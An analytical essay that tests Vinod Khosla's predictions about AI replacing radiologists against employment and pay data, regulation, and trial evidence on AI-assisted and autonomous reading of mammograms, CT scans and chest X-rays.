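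The simplest reason AI absorbed so little of the work is that each tool did only a small part of it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared hundreds of radiology products, but Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, told Lohr that they "for the most part look for one thing". Mousa says about 60% of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of American imaging. A radiologist with a good detector for lung nodules still has to examine the rest of the chest.

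Radiologists' other duties are a weaker explanation than they seem. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader at Works in Progress objected that the total included meals and personal time, along with teaching and interventional procedures that many radiologists never do. Some radiologists do almost nothing but read images. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a night shift. Even if 36% is typical, software that took over all the interpretation would let a department do the same work with about two-thirds of its staff, unless the other duties grew.

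Regulation and insurance also discourage hospitals from replacing radiologists. The FDA lets a developer sell an assistive tool if it shows that the tool matches a product already on the market, but an autonomous tool must also recognise scans it can't handle and refuse them. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final read. According to Mousa, malpractice insurers now often exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, and one sells a policy clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that dropped its radiologists would lose income and carry the risk of lawsuits itself.

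Of these causes, the best supported for the five years the claim covered is that the tools were too narrow to do the whole reading job. Anyone can check this against the products on sale, and it would have kept radiologists employed in 2022 even under permissive rules. The rules are just as well documented, but they decide the outcome only once a machine can do the whole job. More scans per patient is the most likely main cause of the growth in imaging itself, though the evidence for this is thinner.

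### Is the number of radiologists a fair test?

Headcount may be a poor measure of demand, because the supply of radiologists is capped. Nobody can practise without a residency, and hospitals rely heavily on federal money to pay for the positions. In RSNA's *Recruitment and retention tactics*, the radiologist Amita Kamath says it is "really difficult" to add trainees without more federal funding. The article describes the number of positions as "relatively flat" for 30 years, which is too strong given the 33% rise since 2010, but applicants still outnumber positions. In 2025, 961 applicants for diagnostic radiology went without a match.

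Under a cap like this, the number of radiologists depends on how many trainees started five or six years earlier and how many older radiologists retire. If AI had halved the need for radiologists in 2021, the trainees would still have finished, most of the older radiologists would have kept working, and the headcount in 2022 would have looked much the same. But employers would have stopped advertising, and pay would have fallen. So the objection is correct, and pay and vacancies are the better test of demand.

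The five-year claim also fails that test. Most respondents reported understaffing in the year the prediction was supposed to come true, half of the searches to hire radiologists failed the following year, and pay in 2025 was well above its 2015 level even after adjusting for inflation.

Radiologists' pay and the number of radiologists both went up, which in a simple model of supply and demand can happen only if employers wanted more radiologists at any given salary. Departures could also lead to vacancies and high pay, and the share of radiologists who left each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the ACR article, with most of that increase coming before the pandemic. But departures alone would have raised pay while reducing the number of radiologists.

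Chang told Fortune that the number of studies per radiologist keeps rising while the payment for each keeps falling. Some of the extra income is therefore payment for extra work, and radiologists' hourly pay may have risen less than their salaries suggest. Still, their income would be expected to fall, not rise, if their work were no longer needed.

### Did the law save the job?

A better defense of Khosla's claim is that AI could already do the work and only the law prevents it. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that the technology cannot yet replace radiologists on any useful scale. Executives who share Katz's view point to cost savings and to results in screening mammography, a high-volume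 task with a narrow question.

If Katz is right, his claim supports the weaker meaning of "obsolete", that something better exists even though people still hold the job. But he made the claim four years after the deadline, and only about many radiologists, not all of them.

Khosla can't defend the stronger meaning of his claim by pointing to regulation, because that meaning depended on the rules changing too, and the requirement for a physician was publicly known in 2017. Some of the rules also reflect doubts about what the tools can do. The FDA has stricter requirements for autonomous tools because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed, but a developer with good enough evidence can get authorization. The Medicare payment rule doesn't depend on capability, since it would stop even a perfect machine from billing without a physician.

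The rules also allow a great deal of automation short of full replacement. They require a physician to do the final read but set no minimum time for it. If software had been producing reliable complete reports in 2022, a radiologist could have checked and signed many more in a day, although fear of lawsuits would have slowed some down. Hospitals would then have needed fewer radiologists for the same number of scans without any change in the law, but in fact they couldn't find enough radiologists.

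## Do radiologists now harm patients by reading scans themselves?

In breast screening, radiologists who work without AI miss cancers that they would find with it. This supports the milder 2026 version of Khosla's ten-year claim, in which he accused only radiologists who don't use AI of harming patients. In 2019 he had accused every radiologist who kept practising, but no trial has shown that patients would do better if a machine read their scans alone.

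Harm here means a worse outcome than the patient would have had under the alternative. A radiologist who misses a tumour that no other reader would have seen has done no harm in this sense. So the answer depends on the alternative, and arguments about AI in radiology often slide between three comparisons:

- **A radiologist alone against assisted reading.** The 2026 wording needs assisted reading to win.
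- **A radiologist alone against autonomous reading.** Most headlines about AI beating doctors concern this one. The 2019 wording needs autonomous reading to win.
- **Assisted against autonomous reading.** The 2019 wording needs autonomous reading to win here too.

Even if software reads scans better than radiologists who work alone, it can still do worse than radiologists who use it.

### Breast screening with AI

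The best evidence on assisted reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, software gave each mammogram a risk score, one radiologist still read every scan, and a second read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, as Lund University explains.

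*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a later count of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) sets out the results of all three MASAI analyses.

| MASAI | With AI | Without AI |
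| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading than radiologists without it. The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial shows that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure but doesn't show that it was better.

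Going by the rates, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. The other 60 or so may be cancers that would otherwise have been found years later, though some might never have made the woman ill, which is called overdiagnosis. MASAI measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The trial is good evidence that unassisted readers miss cancers, but its evidence that anyone dies as a result is only indirect.

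The German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, was larger but less rigorous than MASAI. It included about 463,000 women at 12 screening sites, where radiologists could choose whether to use the software. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and they called back slightly fewer women for further tests when they used AI. The study did not randomise the women, so part of the difference could reflect which scans the radiologists chose to read with AI, even after statistical adjustment. But the result is close to MASAI's and comes from ordinary practice.

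Better reading could catch only some of the remaining cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and could see signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%). Even that share may overstate avoidable error, since a faint mark is easier to spot when the reader knows there is something to look for.

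### Beyond the breast

Outside breast screening, the broadest new evidence concerns a Chinese system for abdominal CT. Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, and a Zhejiang University hospital described it in *Science* in September 2026. They trained it on more than 400,000 scans and radiologists' reports on them, according to the abstract of *RADAR*, their paper. The software splits the abdomen into organs and matches each one to the part of the report that describes it. Its developers got the idea from watching radiologists check a scan organ by organ.

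RADAR looks for 146 findings, so it covers much more than most tools on sale. In a reading test, 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals raised their sensitivity by about 10% and cut their average reading time by 30.7% when they used it. The software alone had a higher average accuracy than 23 of the 26, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). Both assisted and autonomous reading therefore did well against radiologists working alone, at least in a test that didn't affect any patient's treatment.

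That doesn't make RADAR ready to work unsupervised. Its average AUC was 0.913 at the hospital where it was developed and about 0.895 at eight others. AUC is the probability that the software scores a scan with the abnormality higher than one without it, so at 0.9 it ranks about one pair in ten wrongly. Checking for many findings also produces more false alarms. If a system had a 1% false-alarm rate for each of 146 findings, a healthy patient would get about 1.5 false alarms on average.

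AI can also detect signs of disease that radiologists can't see. A Mayo Clinic group tested a model on CT scans taken before patients were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer, when the tumour was not yet visible to the eye. HealthDay (2026) reported that the model was better than radiologists at identifying those patients. The test set had 493 patients, 63 of whom later developed the cancer. The result strongly supports running such software on existing scans, but it gives little reason to replace radiologists, who still have to read the rest of the abdomen.

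Tests in live hospital work are rarer. *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) describes a week-long trial on more than 1,100 brain scans. A system called NeuroVFM sorted urgent from non-urgent cases with 92.6% accuracy, but its reports missed the critical finding in 21 of the 155 patients who had one. This 13.5% miss rate can't be compared with the average human error rate of 3 to 5% that Knowable Magazine cites, because the human figure is for diagnostic images in general and the NeuroVFM figure counts only patients with something critical to find.

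### How do general-purpose models do on hard cases?

The most recent scores come from RadLE 2.0, the 2026 edition of the "Radiology's Last Exam" benchmark. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India compared 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 difficult cases. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

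The scoring explains much of that gap. Each model had to rate its confidence and could answer "I don't know", which scored zero. A confident right answer earned full points, and a confident wrong answer lost the same number. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. The models' main weakness was therefore recognising which of their answers were wrong. An autonomous reader needs that ability more than an assistant does, because nobody checks its work.

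Models have improved quickly. On the 50 cases in the first edition, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same cases, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released stronger models since the 2026 edition, so 758 probably understates what AI can do now.

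Professional exams are a less useful guide. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer's test of its X-ray model on a simulation of the British radiologists' exam. The exam board replaced the "rapid reporting" part in 2025, and all 25 cases in the simulation of the new part are abnormal. A test without normal scans can't show how often a model would send healthy patients for unnecessary treatment.

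Khosla doesn't think general-purpose models are safe by themselves either. In the talk that Terra transcribed, he put the error rate at over 30% when people use OpenAI's models to decide how urgently a patient needs care. He said such systems need extra layers of checking, and named his son's company as one that supplies them.

### Do radiologists make the AI worse?

Khosla's 2019 wording depends on the answer to this question. As proof that radiologists do harm patients, he offered the Stanford study he described in July 2026 (doctors 73%, AI 88%, doctors with AI 76%). He credited it to Arnold Milstein, a Stanford professor who studies the quality of health care, and said it ran at several centres. He gave no title or journal and didn't mention imaging.

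The closest published match is a trial of GPT-4 that Milstein co-authored and Sánchez reviews. Doctors working from written case descriptions scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This is the pattern Khosla described, but with different numbers. The trial also dates from 2024, which hardly fits his remark that Milstein "just did" the study, so he may have meant a newer one. Either way, it is weak evidence about radiologists, because Sánchez found that AI improved doctors' performance at detecting things in images and failed to improve it only in open-ended reasoning from written cases.

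Khosla's other evidence was his claim that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* has refused since about 2024 to publish papers in which AI beats humans. He took this to mean that everyone now accepts the point, but he cited no statement from the journal. In October 2024 its sister journal *JAMA Network Open* published the GPT-4 trial, in which a model outscored doctors, so at least one JAMA journal was still accepting such results. Editors could also have another reason to reject these papers. Sánchez's review, for example, excluded studies that only ran algorithms on old data because they can't show how doctors and AI perform together.

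The evidence about radiologists is better, but mixed. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study, Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI system read mammograms separately, without showing the radiologists the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that a suspicious score from the AI was enough to send a mammogram to the radiologists' consensus meeting. Among about 55,000 women, the two radiologists found 250 cancers. The AI as sole reader would have found 246, about as many, and adding one radiologist to it would have found 15 more, for a total of 261. With all three readers, the total was 269. The AI was still not autonomous, because radiologists at the consensus meeting decided which women to call back.

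In an experiment with chest X-rays, however, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that showing radiologists an AI's predictions did not reliably improve their diagnoses. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion, so they passed up correct advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* concludes that, unless radiologists can unlearn this, most cases should go to either a human alone or the AI alone. This is the best support from radiology for Khosla's view.

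The two studies are compatible because they combined the radiologist and the AI differently. In Stockholm, the radiologist and the AI read scans independently, and either could flag a scan. In the X-ray experiment, the radiologist saw the AI's answer and could overrule it.

In a hypothetical example quoted by Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz supposes that AI detects 95% of lung nodules and radiologists detect 90%. He says the radiologist would still catch some of the 5% that the AI missed. If their misses were unrelated, the radiologist would catch nine-tenths of those, and together they would find 99.5%. But if the radiologist also wrongly rejected about one in 21 of the AI's correct detections, the gain over AI alone would disappear. In practice, humans and machines tend to miss some of the same difficult nodules, so the gain is smaller and fewer wrong rejections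 would erase it.

Radiologists also follow bad advice. In one mammography experiment, researchers gave radiologists suggestions, some deliberately wrong, and told them the suggestions came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists got about 82% of cases right when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong, and less experienced radiologists did worse. Sánchez says such findings need confirmation because they come from small or simulated studies. Real software is also wrong less often than the experiment's suggestions were.

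Nina Kottler, a radiologist who is chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, proposes tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the software. If the software is 95% accurate and a radiologist accepts 99 results out of 100, someone should talk to that radiologist, who is probably accepting some of the software's errors. She also wants the software to show a confidence level for each result. That would help only if the confidence levels were reliable, and RadLE 2.0 found that for many models they aren't.

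Dependence on AI may do harm more slowly. In a colonoscopy study, doctors used to AI found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients when working without it, down from 28.4% before its introduction. Nobody has shown the same for radiologists, but Xiao Wenbo, head of radiology at the hospital that helped develop RADAR, worries about it. With the software, junior doctors there write reports close to a senior's standard, but without it they return to their old level. Xiao wants them to read each scan first and then compare their answer with the AI's.

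### Where can AI read scans alone?

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has been certified in Europe since 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and sends all the others to a radiologist. It therefore removes some routine work but never diagnoses a disease by itself.

Current AI systems in radiology are approved only to support a doctor's decision, according to Seth in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients*. The FDA has authorised autonomous AI to check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, but radiologists don't read these photographs. In the 900-person trial behind that decision, the software caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients.

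Some American hospital leaders, including Mitchell Katz, want to let AI read some mammograms alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* looked back at Norwegian mammograms that software had scored from 1 to 10. The software gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 44.5% of interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings. If a hospital let the software clear every mammogram below the top score, it would miss 6.5% of the cancers that radiologists now find at screening. It could more than make up for this by catching the interval cancers that score 10, but only if doctors could distinguish the women who have them from the healthy women who also score 10.

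Rishi Seth, the radiologist who published a reply to Katz, is chief medical innovation officer at Rad AI, which Khosla's firm funds. He therefore has an interest in the company's customers keeping their jobs. He argues that AI can detect abnormalities but can't yet judge what they mean for a particular patient. He also argues that it's unclear who would be responsible for an autonomous system's mistakes, since vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses. He adds that radiologists' salaries are less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs, so replacing them would save little.

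Only the argument about judgement bears directly on harm. A patient whose cancer the machine finds is better off even if it's unclear who would have been liable for missing it. Seth also concedes that autonomous reading will very probably become viable once developers have tested it in many different settings, so his disagreement with Khosla is mostly about timing.

### What study would test the 2019 wording?

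Researchers would have to randomise patients in ordinary practice to have their scans read either by software alone or by a radiologist assisted by software, and then follow their health. Both groups would need the same software, because otherwise a difference in results could be due to the better product rather than the radiologist. The trial would also have to count unnecessary treatment and delay. Khosla complains that patients wait three days for a radiologist's report, and a machine that was no more accurate could still save lives by being faster.

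A breast screening trial is unlikely to give an answer by June 2029. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its interval-cancer results in January 2026, so a similar trial that started in early 2027 would report in late 2031. Measuring deaths from breast cancer would take even longer. A trial of emergency scans would be quicker, because a missed bleed in the brain can kill within days. It would also be a harder test for the machine, which would have to interpret whatever the scan showed.
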